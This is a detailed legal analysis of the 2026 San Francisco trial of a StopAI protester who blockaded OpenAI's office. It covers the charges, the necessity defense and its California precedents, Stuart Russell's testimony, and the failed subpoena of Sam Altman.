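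One could also argue that this approach is unconstitutional. The court in *In re Brown* based its requirement of violence on the right to assemble peaceably, and the same right could protect a peaceful group whose only crime is a minor trespass. Otherwise, a protester who commits a small offense with one other person automatically commits a second offense. But the court did not extend the requirement that far, and no court is likely to recognize a right to assemble to commit a crime.

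### Refusing to disperse

The District Attorney describes the fourth conviction as refusing to disperse "at a riot," but section 409 also applies to people who stay at an unlawful assembly, and that is almost certainly what Foley set out to prove. Under the standard definition, a riot involves force, violence, or a threat of violence that people can carry out immediately, and the District Attorney's account of the afternoon mentions none of these.

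If the jury found an unlawful assembly, most of this charge was easy to prove. Kaufmyn was there, and she stayed when officers asked her to move. Foley did not have to show that she had taken part in the assembly, because the offense covers anyone who remains at the scene after an order to leave, even a bystander. Without an unlawful assembly, the charge failed. A police officer cannot make a gathering unlawful by declaring it so, as one of the trial judges told the jury in the San Francisco State cases.

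It is less certain that the police gave the right kind of order. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2686. Refusal to Disperse* (2025), an officer must direct people, in the name of the People of the State, to disperse immediately. The officer doesn't have to use exact words, but a reasonable person must understand that an officer is ordering everyone to leave the area. The offer of the sidewalk resembles a property owner's request more than an order to break up a gathering, since the protesters could have regrouped there and continued. But the officers may also have given a formal order that the District Attorney's release leaves out.

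The college official had similarly told the San Francisco State demonstrators that they could move to an athletic field. Their juries acquitted them of failing to disperse but convicted them of the other charges. *In re Brown* does not explain the acquittals, but it records evidence that many people in the crowd never heard the announcements. Kaufmyn could hardly have argued that she didn't hear the officers, because she was one of a handful of people in a doorway and the officers spoke to them directly.

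### Why prosecutors chose these charges

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins has not publicly explained why her office charged misdemeanors. She probably had grounds for felony charges. In California, an agreement between two or more people to commit even a misdemeanor can be charged as felony conspiracy, and StopAI had announced its blockades in writing. Her office had already brought felony charges against protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge.

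Prosecutors in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, brought heavier charges against Zoe Rosenberg, an animal welfare activist who took four chickens from a Perdue Farms poultry plant. Like the StopAI defendants, she did not deny what she had done but argued that she was entitled to do it. After a seven-week trial, a jury convicted her of felony conspiracy, trespassing and other charges, and a judge sentenced her to 90 days in jail and two years of probation (Fortune, 2025). Unlike Rosenberg, the StopAI protesters took no property, and the only damage that any account describes was to their own chain.

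Misdemeanor charges had practical advantages for the District Attorney too. A felony case would have required a preliminary hearing or a grand jury, and a hearing would have given StopAI another public chance to talk about extinction months before the trial. Felony charges would also have made the defendants look more like martyrs, which they wanted. Neither Jenkins nor Foley has publicly mentioned these considerations, so they are only possible reasons.

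Charging four overlapping offenses protected the prosecution against losing the case on a single point. Doubts about the closed office weakened the two charges about business more than the charges about the assembly. A flaw in the dispersal order would have affected only the last charge. Section 602.1 expressly leaves other laws in force, so Foley could use it alongside the general trespass law. However, this approach complicated the case, because jurors had to consider purposes, entrances and orders even though most of the facts were simple.

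Prosecutors did not bring a simpler charge under section 602(o) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to refuse to leave private property that is not open to the general public after a request from the owner or from an officer acting for the owner. That offense requires neither interference with business nor an unlawful assembly. On the District Attorney's version of events, it fits a closed corporate office better than section 602.1 does. Prosecutors may have thought it did not capture what made the protest serious, the attempt to shut a company down. They may also have been unsure whether the area outside the doors was closed to the public.

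### Going to trial

The District Attorney could have ended the case without a jury trial through a plea bargain or a diversion program. California judges can also offer diversion for most misdemeanors, even if the prosecutor objects. Neither the District Attorney's release nor the coverage by KQED and Gazetteer SF mentions a plea or diversion offer, so it is unclear whether Kaufmyn turned one down.

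Deals are common in protest cases. In Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco, prosecutors charged a group of Stanford protesters with felonies over vandalism. One defendant told Mountain View Voice (2025) that by November 2025 three students had accepted misdemeanor pleas, three had taken alternatives that might involve community service, and five were going to trial. The prosecutors' office replied that nothing was final. The students had a strong reason to negotiate, because a plea could spare them a felony conviction. Kaufmyn faced only misdemeanors from the start, and a deal would have meant giving up the trial, which she wanted most. StopAI told KQED that hers would be the first trial in history where "a jury of normal people" would be asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

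Kaufmyn and her co-defendants had also given up much of the ordinary defense by publicly admitting that they blocked the doors. She could hardly dispute that she was there, acted deliberately and stayed when the police asked her to move. Foley still had to prove every element, because the admission was not a guilty plea. It did not settle whether the office was open to the public, whether the protest had constitutional protection, or whether the police gave a proper order to disperse. KQED reported a broader admission by all three defendants, that they "prevented business operations at OpenAI as charged," but the wording is the reporter's and refers to months of protests, some of them on working days.

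The technical arguments were also hard to reconcile with the defense Kaufmyn wanted to present, that blocking the office was necessary to slow the development of dangerous AI. A jury persuaded that a closed office had no business to interrupt would have had trouble seeing what the blockade could have prevented.

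## The necessity defense and what jurors were allowed to hear

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, could challenge individual charges on technical grounds, but to win a full acquittal she probably needed jurors to be allowed to consider why Kaufmyn had blocked the door. The necessity defense would have allowed this, because a defendant who proves necessity is not guilty even if the prosecutor has proved every element of the crime. California's appellate judges describe the defense as a public policy decision not to punish someone "despite proof of the crime."

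The defense also suited StopAI's political aims, because it would have made the danger of AI central to the trial. Before its members' court date in January 2025, StopAI told supporters that blocking OpenAI was justified because the company "is building something that could kill everyone." Without the defense, Foley could object that testimony about extinction was irrelevant, and the judge could tell jurors to disregard the protesters' reasons. The judge had apparently not ruled on the defense by the morning the trial opened. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Mishaan would argue for the defense, and talked about what would happen "if we get the necessity defense."

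### What a defendant has to prove

The standard wording for jurors comes from the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Applied to Kaufmyn, it would have required her to prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
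4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed it was necessary in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant has the burden of proof, but the standard is lower than the one for proving a crime. She has to show that all six items are more likely than not to be true. Kaufmyn apparently did not have to prove that extinction itself was more likely than not, because the standard applies to the six items, and people can face an emergency even when disaster is far from certain, for example if a building has a one-in-five chance of collapsing.

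To decide whether there is substantial evidence for the defense, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find necessity if it accepted all the defense's evidence as true. Mishaan's expert witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. Under this test, Judge Michael Begert, who presided over the trial, had to assume that Russell was right and did not have to decide whether AI is dangerous. He then had to ask whether there was evidence for the other elements of the defense. Federal judges in the western states follow a similar rule, according to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*.

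A judge can decide whether to allow the necessity defense before the trial, after the defense summarizes the evidence it plans to present, or wait until the witnesses have testified. The timing can matter to a protester almost as much as the result, because an early refusal usually keeps jurors from hearing the evidence, while a late one comes after they have heard it.

### How California courts have ruled in earlier cases

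No California statute sets out a general necessity defense. Judges developed the defense case by case, mostly for people who faced sudden physical danger. About a month before Kaufmyn's trial, the Court of Appeal reviewed that history in *People v. Hsiung* (2026), reproduced by animallaw.info. The table lists that decision and five earlier ones the court discussed.

| Decision | What the defendants did | Could jurors consider necessity? | Main reason |
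| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *People v. Lovercamp* (1974) | Escaped from prison to avoid a sexual attack by other inmates | Yes | The threat was immediate, and there was no realistic way to get help |
| *In re Weller* (1985) | Trespassed at a nuclear missile plant in protest | No | They did not have enough evidence that they lacked a legal alternative |
| *People v. Garziano* (1991) | Committed crimes while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic | No | Abortion was a protected right |
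| *In re Eichorn* (1998) | Slept in a public park while homeless, despite a local ban | Yes | Lack of sleep was arguably a significant evil, and he could not afford another place to sleep |
| *People v. Youngblood* (2001) | Hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia | No | State law expressly allows the euthanasia of cats |
| *People v. Hsiung* (2026) | Led activists onto an egg farm and supported others who trespassed at a duck farm | No | They had planned the actions well in advance, so there was no emergency |

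*Weller* is the older case most similar to StopAI's. The defendants feared a technology that could kill millions of people, and they trespassed at a plant that made it. The lack of evidence about alternatives was enough for the judges to rule against them without denying the danger of nuclear missiles. Justice Clinton White acknowledged that history may judge some illegal acts to have been necessary, and mentioned the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad. But he thought people could make that judgment only in hindsight. Until then, he wrote, those who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions."

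The abortion-clinic ruling is less directly relevant because it prevents people from using necessity to justify interfering with someone else's constitutional rights, and no court has recognized a constitutional right to build AGI. But it reflects a broader principle, which also decided the cat case, that a court should not use this defense to override choices lawmakers have already made. Foley could have pointed out that developing AI is legal. Mishaan could have replied that no statute expressly authorizes a company to risk everyone's lives, and that preventing mass death is surely public policy in California.

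*Hsiung* was the hardest precedent for her. Wayne Hsiung is a lawyer who co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. In 2018 he and several hundred activists went to an egg farm in Sonoma County, where some of them entered the barns and took chickens they believed were suffering. He had videos from earlier visits, a veterinarian's opinion, and a law professor's written opinion that the necessity defense should succeed. He had also reported the farm to the authorities, who took no action. The trial judge still refused to let jurors consider necessity, and in 2023 they convicted him on three of four counts.

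The Court of Appeal agreed that he was not entitled to the defense. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that animal cruelty could be a significant enough evil, but ruled against him because there was no emergency. They quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as an "unforeseen" combination of circumstances, and the activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian, trained people and scheduled their actions around an annual conference. The justices also doubted that he had run out of legal options. California law lets anyone make a sworn complaint of animal cruelty to a magistrate, who must then issue a warrant, and there was no evidence that he had made one.

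Published decisions of the Court of Appeal bind trial judges throughout California, so Begert had to follow this one, though it could still be overturned. According to Roemer's *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (2026), both Hsiung's lawyers and the state's Attorney General asked the California Supreme Court to review it, for opposite reasons. The petition dates from June 8, the day before the District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction. On July 29, the justices refused to review the decision or withdraw it as a precedent (Supreme Court of California, *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026*, 2026).

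### Whether the blockade met the test

Mishaan would have had little trouble meeting three of the six requirements. Kaufmyn had not contributed to the supposed emergency, and her willingness to go to jail was good evidence that she believed what she said. It would also have been hard to show that the blockade created a greater danger than the one she feared, because the office was closed and the risk of a chained door trapping people in a fire is tiny compared with human extinction. After the verdict, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins did accuse protesters of endangering public safety "as a means to an end."

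It was much harder to show an emergency. Neither KQED nor Golden Gate Xpress reported any claim that OpenAI was about to turn on a dangerous system that weekend. Nine months later, Kaufmyn was still talking about a risk within one to three years. The Court of Appeal had found no emergency at farms where activists believed animals were already suffering, so it was unlikely to accept one based on a forecast. The blockade was also planned. StopAI had announced that members would risk arrest, and someone had brought a chain and a padlock.

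Mishaan's best answer was that whether something counts as an emergency should depend on how much time is left to prevent the harm, which may be much less than the time until the harm occurs. If nobody can control AI that surpasses humans once it exists, the last chance to stop it comes before the danger is obvious or anyone has been hurt. The case of the homeless man gives this some support, because he predictably needed sleep every night.

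Animal rights lawyers made a related argument in *Hsiung*. Christopher Berry of the Nonhuman Rights Project told Roemer that cruelty "does not stop being an emergency simply because it is ongoing," and that an emergency exists when every lawful option has failed and the authorities refuse to act. The justices noted that under some versions of the defense, the immediacy of the danger is only one factor in whether the defendant's belief was reasonable. But they applied the stricter rule, which requires a defendant to show that the harm was imminent.

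The requirement that Kaufmyn had no legal alternative was almost as difficult to meet. She could vote, lobby legislators, go to court, and protest without blocking anyone. The police had pointed out a legal alternative a few feet away. After her sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that the legislators at City Hall were "the ones that need to stop those companies." A prosecutor would say something similar about how to pursue her goal properly.

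The defense could have argued that these alternatives were inadequate. Experts had been warning about extinction for years while AI companies moved faster. In September 2024, five months before the blockade, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring safety measures for the most powerful AI models. In the prison case, the judges accepted that a history of futile complaints could excuse an inmate from complaining again. In 2021, the Washington Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a protest when it let a pastor who had blocked a railway line over coal and oil shipments present evidence that legal methods had failed. But a campaign that has not yet persuaded lawmakers still has legal options, and the justices in *Hsiung* said they disagreed with the Washington decision to the extent that it conflicted with California law.

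Another question was whether chaining one door could prevent anything. Federal courts require a defendant to have reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm. California's instruction doesn't list this as a separate requirement, but the issue still arises because both Kaufmyn and a reasonable person must have believed that the act was "necessary to prevent" the harm. The police cut the chain that afternoon. OpenAI's staff could work elsewhere, its models ran in distant data centers, and other companies were building similar systems. Even a blockade on a working day would have delayed the company only by hours.

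StopAI could have described the blockade as one of a series, each adding to the delay and the public pressure. The organizer who announced the October 2024 blockade had made this kind of argument, but it creates a problem for a necessity defense. Public pressure works by persuading voters, officials or the company to act, and people can usually try to do that legally.

Mishaan's best evidence was about the danger. Russell, like Altman, had signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, so Foley would have had trouble portraying the fear as irrational. But the defense also required that a reasonable person would believe the illegal act was necessary, and Russell's expertise in AI gave him no special authority on whether chaining an office door would help.

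Foley could therefore accept everything Russell believed about AI and still ask Begert to refuse the defense, on the grounds that there was no emergency that day, Kaufmyn had legal alternatives, and the blockade could not have worked. Mishaan's strongest reply was that if the possible harm is the death of everyone, even a small reduction in the risk might justify blocking a door for an afternoon. She could add that California courts generally treat necessity as a question of fact for jurors to decide. After *Hsiung*, Foley had the better legal argument, but jurors might have been more sympathetic to Mishaan's, so it mattered a great deal whether Begert or the jury decided.

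### Another way to present the protesters' reasons

*Hsiung* also helped the defense in one respect. The Court of Appeal overturned two of Hsiung's convictions because the trial judge had not let jurors consider whether he honestly believed that necessity made his actions legal. The justices held that such a belief can be a defense to some crimes even if the defendant was wrong about the law.

Whether a mistake about the law can help a defendant depends on the kind of intent the crime requires. For many offenses, the prosecutor only has to show that the defendant meant to do the act, and a mistake about the law is no excuse. Other offenses require a further purpose, which lawyers call specific intent, and a sincere mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked it. The Court of Appeal classified one of the charges against Kaufmyn, trespass with intent to interfere with a business,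 as a specific intent crime.

Foley's office filed the charges before the Court of Appeal ruled, so it could hardly have foreseen the problem. Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave private property stood because that offense does not require specific intent. Prosecutors did not bring that simpler charge against Kaufmyn, which gave Mishaan a chance to talk about what her client believed.

Kaufmyn had weaker evidence of such a mistake than Hsiung, who had carried a law professor's opinion onto the farm. She had StopAI's public notice and Reichstadter's speech at the door, but there are no reports that she got legal advice before the blockade. The police warnings would not have ruled out this defense, because the justices said in *Hsiung* that a person can know that trespassing is a crime and still believe that the law makes an exception.

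Seth Schalit of the state Attorney General's office objected strongly to this part of the ruling. He argued that it turned a defendant's own moral code into a defense, so that "a belief in necessity is now a defense." Simpson expected a smaller effect. In *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, Simpson advised farm owners that a legal opinion written by a sympathetic lawyer to reach the desired result would probably undermine a claim of good faith.

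The ruling also could not have cleared Kaufmyn of every charge. Arguing honest mistake might have helped against the unlawful assembly charge, which also depends on what the defendant knew, but *Hsiung* did not address that offense. That argument would have been harder to use against the charge of refusing to disperse. Of these arguments, only necessity could have led to an acquittal on every count.

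### What Judge Begert ruled

It is not clear whether Begert allowed the necessity defense. Gazetteer SF published articles on the morning the trial opened and after the sentencing, but neither reports his decision. The District Attorney's release does not mention necessity or Russell. The judge's written jury instructions or the court's minutes would settle the question, but none of these accounts quotes them.

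Russell did testify as an expert witness for Kaufmyn, so Begert must have found his testimony relevant to something. There are several explanations.

Begert may have allowed the defense and instructed the jury on it, and the jurors may have rejected it. Kaufmyn's reaction fits this explanation. She told Gazetteer SF she was surprised that the jury had found her guilty "given the testimony we had from" Russell, which suggests she thought his testimony could have led to an acquittal. The Israeli news site ynet also wrote, in the summary above its article *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), that the jury was not convinced that the fear of AI justified breaking the law. But this is one sentence from a foreign outlet two months after the trial, and it could be a journalist's way of describing a guilty verdict. It would also have been surprising for a judge to give the instruction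 so soon after *Hsiung*.

He may instead have refused the necessity defense but let Russell testify about whether Kaufmyn's beliefs were sincere, as they related to her intent. This would have been the most cautious response to *Hsiung*. The Court of Appeal had just overturned convictions because a judge had excluded this kind of evidence, but it had not required judges to instruct juries on necessity in planned protests. However, Hsiung's experts had advised him before he acted. Russell's opinions would show what Kaufmyn believed only if she had already known about them, for example from his books or interviews.

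Begert could also have postponed the decision, heard Russell and the other witnesses, and then refused to instruct the jury on necessity because the evidence was too weak. The jurors would then have heard about the dangers of AI but received no instruction that let them acquit her on that basis. Kaufmyn might still have felt that his testimony should have persuaded them.

Finally, Begert may have admitted the testimony only as background to the protest. ArcaMax reported that in the Santa Clara County case against Stanford demonstrators, Judge Chew refused the prosecution's request to exclude the defendants' political motives but said that any discussion of them would be "severely limited." Chew asked the defense lawyers to be careful with the word "genocide" and planned to tell the jury how it could use the evidence. Begert could have treated the word "extinction" similarly, although he would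 not have needed an expert if he wanted only a little background.

The explanation based on *Hsiung* fits the law best, but Kaufmyn's comments fit better with a jury that was allowed to consider necessity. The trial's length might have been a clue, because Kaufmyn had expected a longer trial with the defense, but the exact opening date is unknown. Any limits Begert placed on what Russell could say are also unknown. Jenkins said that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger the public for a cause, and Foley praised the jurors for focusing on "the facts of the case and the governing law." Prosecutors could have made either comment regardless of how the judge had ruled.

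### The same expert in *Musk v. Altman*

A few weeks earlier, a federal judge in Oakland had decided how much Russell could tell a different jury. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing Altman and the company, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission by turning a nonprofit into a business. Musk hired Russell as an expert witness, and OpenAI's lawyers tried to keep him from testifying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, they called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist." The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, responded that Altman had signed the same warning about extinction as Russell.

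On April 30, 2026, the day the Court of Appeal decided *Hsiung*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could testify but could not discuss extinction or catastrophe. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, objected that these were real risks and that "we all could die because of AI," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She replied that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks. More importantly, the claims before her concerned a charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, but added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

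Russell could still discuss many other risks. He told the jury about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who had developed psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also described a winner-take-all race in which the first company to build AGI would have a growing lead. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* lists cybersecurity and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, among the other risks he raised. The jury heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that AI "could also kill everyone."

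Evidence is relevant only if it helps prove something the jury has to decide. The Oakland jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken promises about a nonprofit, and the answer did not depend on how dangerous AI is. Testimony about the end of humanity would have done little to help jurors answer that question, and it might have frightened them into deciding the case on other grounds.

In San Francisco, the danger of AI was part of the necessity defense. Jurors would have needed to hear how serious the harm might be to decide whether Kaufmyn had acted to prevent a serious harm and whether a reasonable person would have agreed with her. But if Begert rejected the defense before Russell testified, evidence about extinction would have been almost as irrelevant to a trespass trial as to a dispute over a charity, except where it helped show what Kaufmyn intended.

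Kaufmyn also had a stronger right than Musk to present her evidence. As a criminal defendant, she had a constitutional right to "a meaningful opportunity to present a complete defense." Musk, who was suing for damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, had no equivalent protection. OpenAI's lawyers could argue against Russell's testimony in Oakland, where the company was a defendant, but in Kaufmyn's trial it was the alleged victim, so that task fell to Foley.

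Gonzalez Rogers's ruling did not bind a state judge. Taha (2026) reported in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* that the federal jury found on May 18 that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

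## The attempt to make Sam Altman testify

The defense wanted jurors to hear from Altman as well as Russell. It tried to call Altman as a witness in November 2025, about seven months before Kaufmyn's trial. StopAI's members liked to quote his warnings about AI.

### The service on stage

On the night of Monday, November 3, Altman held a public conversation with Steve Kerr, coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco. Manny Yekutiel, who runs a local venue for civic and political events, hosted. Simon and Council (2025), who were in the audience for the news site SFGATE, reported in *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* that a man left his second-row seat, jumped onto the stage and held out a piece of paper. He mentioned the public defender's office and said he had a subpoena for Altman. Yekutiel got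 up to block him, took the paper and passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security official, who walked off with it. Altman stayed in his chair. Guards led the man out while the audience booed.

Valerie Ibarra, a spokesperson for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, confirmed the next day that the man was an investigator for the office and called Altman "a potential witness in a pending criminal case." Yekutiel said he had suspected a stunt, though he hadn't seen what was on the paper. StopAI had claimed credit on X overnight, which made a stunt seem more likely.

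Ibarra also explained that the investigator had gone to a theater because the office had already made "several prior attempts" to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Her statement, which also appears in Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, includes no dates or details of what went wrong. Her explanation is plausible, because in California someone normally has to hand a subpoena to the witness in person. A subpoena sent by mail or electronically counts only if the witness acknowledges receiving it, so leaving one with a receptionist or uploading it to a website would have worked only if Altman cooperated. At a ticketed event, the investigator knew where Altman would be and could get close to him.

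This doesn't fully explain why he acted in the first moments of the show. He could have waited outside afterward, though Altman might have left by another door. The office could also have asked Altman's lawyers to accept the subpoena for him, and Ibarra did not say whether it had. Publicity may therefore have been part of the reason, and StopAI got plenty of it. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) lists the subpoena among the actions that made the group notorious, alongside a monthly protest and the hunger strike. However, the defendants could not have served Altman themselves, because California bars defendants from serving subpoenas in their own cases.

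Altman never touched the subpoena. Simon and Council pointed to guidance from California's courts that a person who refuses to take a subpoena can still count as served, and The Daily Beast reported the same rule. The rule does not quite fit this case, since Altman didn't refuse the subpoena and Yekutiel got to it first. But the investigator had come close enough to tell Altman what he was delivering, and a judge would probably not excuse a witness because his host reached the subpoena before he did. Altman's lawyers may have argued that he wasn't properly served. KQED reported that they tried to have the subpoena thrown out, but it did not report their grounds, and one of the lawyers, Gabriel Bronshteyn, declined to comment.

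### When a defendant can force someone to testify

The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to "compulsory process for obtaining witnesses in his favor," and California's constitution contains a similar right. The idea is that the government can compel people to testify against a defendant, so the defendant should be able to compel testimony for the defense.

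A defense lawyer in California can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first, so when Altman was subpoenaed at the theater, no judge had yet considered whether he had anything useful to tell a jury. Quartz reported that he was now "required to appear." He could be held in contempt of court for ignoring a valid subpoena, but he could still ask a judge to cancel it.

A defendant's right to call a witness is strong when the witness knows something important about the events. In *Washington v. Texas* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a murder conviction because state law barred the defendant from calling a man convicted of the same killing. That man would have testified that the defendant tried to persuade him to leave before the shooting and then ran away. The justices stressed that this testimony was relevant and material, meaning it could have affected the verdict.

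The Supreme Court explained the limits of the right to compel testimony in *United States v. Valenzuela-Bernal* (1982), after the government had deported two potential witnesses before the defense could interview them. The defendant had to make a plausible showing that their testimony would have been material and favorable to him, and that it would not merely have repeated what other witnesses could say.

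A witness usually raises these limits with the trial judge in a motion to quash the subpoena. The judge can ask the defense to summarize what the witness would say and how it would help. The witness can argue that the testimony is irrelevant, would only duplicate other evidence, or is protected by a legal privilege, or that the subpoena was improperly served or is meant to harass. Even if the testimony is relevant, a California judge can exclude it when the time it would take, or the danger of confusing or prejudicing the jury, substantially outweighs its value.

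California also limits the questioning of executives in civil lawsuits. In *Liberty Mutual Insurance Co. v. Superior Court* (1992), the Court of Appeal restricted a plaintiff's attempt to question the insurer's chief executive under oath before trial. The plaintiff first had to show that the executive had unique or superior personal knowledge of the dispute, or try to get the information from other people. The rule does not apply directly to a criminal trial, where the defendant has a constitutional right to call witnesses. But its reasoning would have been useful to Altman's lawyers, since the head of a large company could otherwise spend much of his time testifying about matters his employees know better.

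### Using Altman's warnings without Altman

Reichstadter told KQED that Altman had been called to testify "that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity." The defense could not count on Altman saying that. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the purpose was to obtain evidence from Altman that would support the necessity defense. The defense would most naturally have started with his public statements.

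Altman made the remark about "lights out for all of us" in January 2023 and signed the statement on extinction that May. Gazetteer SF's *A table divided* reports that he also told the audience at the Sydney Goldstein Theater that AI is unusual because "it could go really wrong," and people laughed. The defense could easily prove that he had said these things, but it would have been harder to get a judge to let jurors treat them as evidence that AI is dangerous.

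The obstacle was the rule against hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered in court to prove that what it says is true. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. If Mishaan had played a recording of the "lights out" remark to prove that AI could kill everyone, Foley could have objected that he could not ask Altman what he meant, how likely he thought it was, or whether he still believed it.

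The hearsay rule has an exception for statements by an opposing party. In Oakland, Musk could use Altman's past statements against him because Altman was a defendant. Altman's statements did not qualify in Kaufmyn's case because the parties were Kaufmyn and the People of the State of California, and OpenAI was only the alleged victim.

California also makes an exception for statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not make them unless they were true, but only if the speaker is unavailable to testify. Altman's warnings would have been hard to fit into this category because he had made them voluntarily and repeatedly, and they had not stopped investors from funding OpenAI.

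Altman's testimony would have solved most of this problem. If he agreed that AI might kill everyone, jurors could consider that as testimony. If he played down the danger, Mishaan could confront him with his earlier statements. California lets jurors treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as evidence that it was true, while federal courts usually allow this only if it was made under oath. The defense therefore had a legitimate legal reason to want Altman in person, even though his warnings were available online.

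The defense did not need Altman's testimony to show what the protesters believed. If Kaufmyn testified that she had heard his "lights out" remark and that it frightened her, the remark would not be hearsay, because its effect on her would be the same whether or not he was right. The judge could tell jurors to consider the remark only as evidence of that effect. The remark would also help show that her fear was reasonable, since the fear could have come from the head of the company whose door she blocked.

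The date of each statement mattered for this use. When Kaufmyn sat down outside OpenAI in February 2025, she could have known about both of Altman's 2023 warnings, but not about what he said at the theater more than eight months later. The table summarizes how jurors might have heard his warnings and what they could have used them for.

| How jurors would hear the warning | As proof that AI is dangerous | As evidence of what Kaufmyn believed |
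| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman testifies | Yes, if he repeats it or contradicts it on the stand | Only if she knew about it before the blockade |
| Kaufmyn testifies about what she had read or heard | No, because it would be hearsay | Yes, if she learned of it before the blockade |
| Mishaan plays a recording or shows a document | Probably not, unless a hearsay exception applies | Yes, with evidence that Kaufmyn already knew about it |
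| Russell mentions it while explaining his opinion | To a limited extent, as background to his own view | Not without evidence that she already knew about it |

Having Russell as an expert witness made Altman's testimony less necessary. Experts can rely on hearsay in forming their opinions and can describe the general state of knowledge in their field. If the judge permitted it, Russell could tell jurors directly that he thought advanced AI might escape human control, and Foley could cross-examine him. But he could not provide an admission from inside the industry, which was why StopAI was so interested in Altman.

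### Whether Altman had anything to add

The defense could make a respectable argument that Altman knew things Russell did not. In February 2025 he was running the company, with access to its unreleased models, safety tests and plans. If he had thought then that OpenAI was months away from building something it could not control, his testimony would have helped show that there was an emergency, which was the weakest part of the necessity defense. Jurors might also have found the danger easier to believe if they heard about it from someone building the technology, because a prosecutor could more easily portray an activist or an academic critic as an alarmist.

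But no public evidence suggests that Altman would have said anything of the kind. His best-known remark described a worst case, without a date or a probability. The signatories of the 2023 statement did not endorse breaking the law. To show that Altman's testimony was material, the defense needed a reason to think he would go further under oath. A confidential document or a former employee's account might have been enough, but none of the reporting on the subpoena mentions either.

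Altman had no known connection with the blockade. Neither the San Francisco District Attorney nor the reporters at the scene said he was there that Saturday. Some facts about OpenAI were in dispute, such as whether its headquarters was open to the public and what business the protesters had interrupted, but a security manager or a receptionist could have answered those questions better than the chief executive.

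Foley could also have agreed that Altman made the statements, or even conceded the danger for the purposes of the trial. Altman would then have had little to testify about, because California's Evidence Code defines relevant evidence as evidence that bears on a "disputed fact." Neither side has said publicly whether Foley considered this.

StopAI made it easier to accuse the defense of seeking publicity. In its post claiming credit for the subpoena, it accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth." Reichstadter presented Altman's subpoena as an achievement of the blockades, which suggests that he saw it as part of the campaign. But wanting publicity does not make a subpoena improper if the witness has material evidence, and Mishaan's duty was to defend her client. StopAI's sincerity also could not make Altman's testimony relevant.

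Inconvenience to Altman was a weak reason to excuse him. He worked in San Francisco, and a judge could have limited his testimony to an hour or two. In May 2026 he testified before a jury across the bay, in Musk's lawsuit. Schrager, a reporter for the legal newspaper Daily Journal, wrote that Altman's own lawyer asked him about OpenAI's commitment to its mission, and that Musk's lawyer challenged him over his honesty and the board's decision to fire him. Unlike in the StopAI case, Altman was a defendant and had taken part in the events the jury was considering.

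Altman's lawyers probably had the better argument in late 2025, because no judge is known to have allowed the necessity defense by then. Without that defense, the danger of AI was relevant mainly to the question of what Kaufmyn believed, and Altman knew nothing about that. If a judge had allowed it, there would have been a reasonable case for having Altman testify briefly about what OpenAI knew in February 2025 of the risks. Kaufmyn seems to have understood this, because on the morning her trial opened she told Gazetteer SF that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the court granted the necessity defense.

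### The rulings

On November 21, Judge Evangelista left the motion to quash to the trial judge. KQED did not report her reasons, but this was sensible because the trial judge would also decide which defenses the jury could consider, and whether Altman's testimony was material depended on those defenses.

The judge ruled against Kaufmyn's side in December, according to Gazetteer SF's article on the opening of the trial. That article is the only report of the ruling. It mentions the ruling in half a sentence, in a passage about what Kaufmyn had told the reporter, so the information probably came from her. No published account quotes a written order, names the judge or explains the decision. KQED's December 5 article did not mention the ruling, which suggests that the judge ruled later in the month.

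The timing is a little strange because the motion was supposed to wait for the trial judge, and by December 5 the court had postponed the trial until the end of January. The court may have chosen a trial judge early, or Evangelista or one of her colleagues may have decided the motion after all. Nothing published connects Begert with the December ruling. Kaufmyn may also have been speaking loosely. A subpoena orders a witness to appear on a particular date, so this one may have lapsed when the trial moved.

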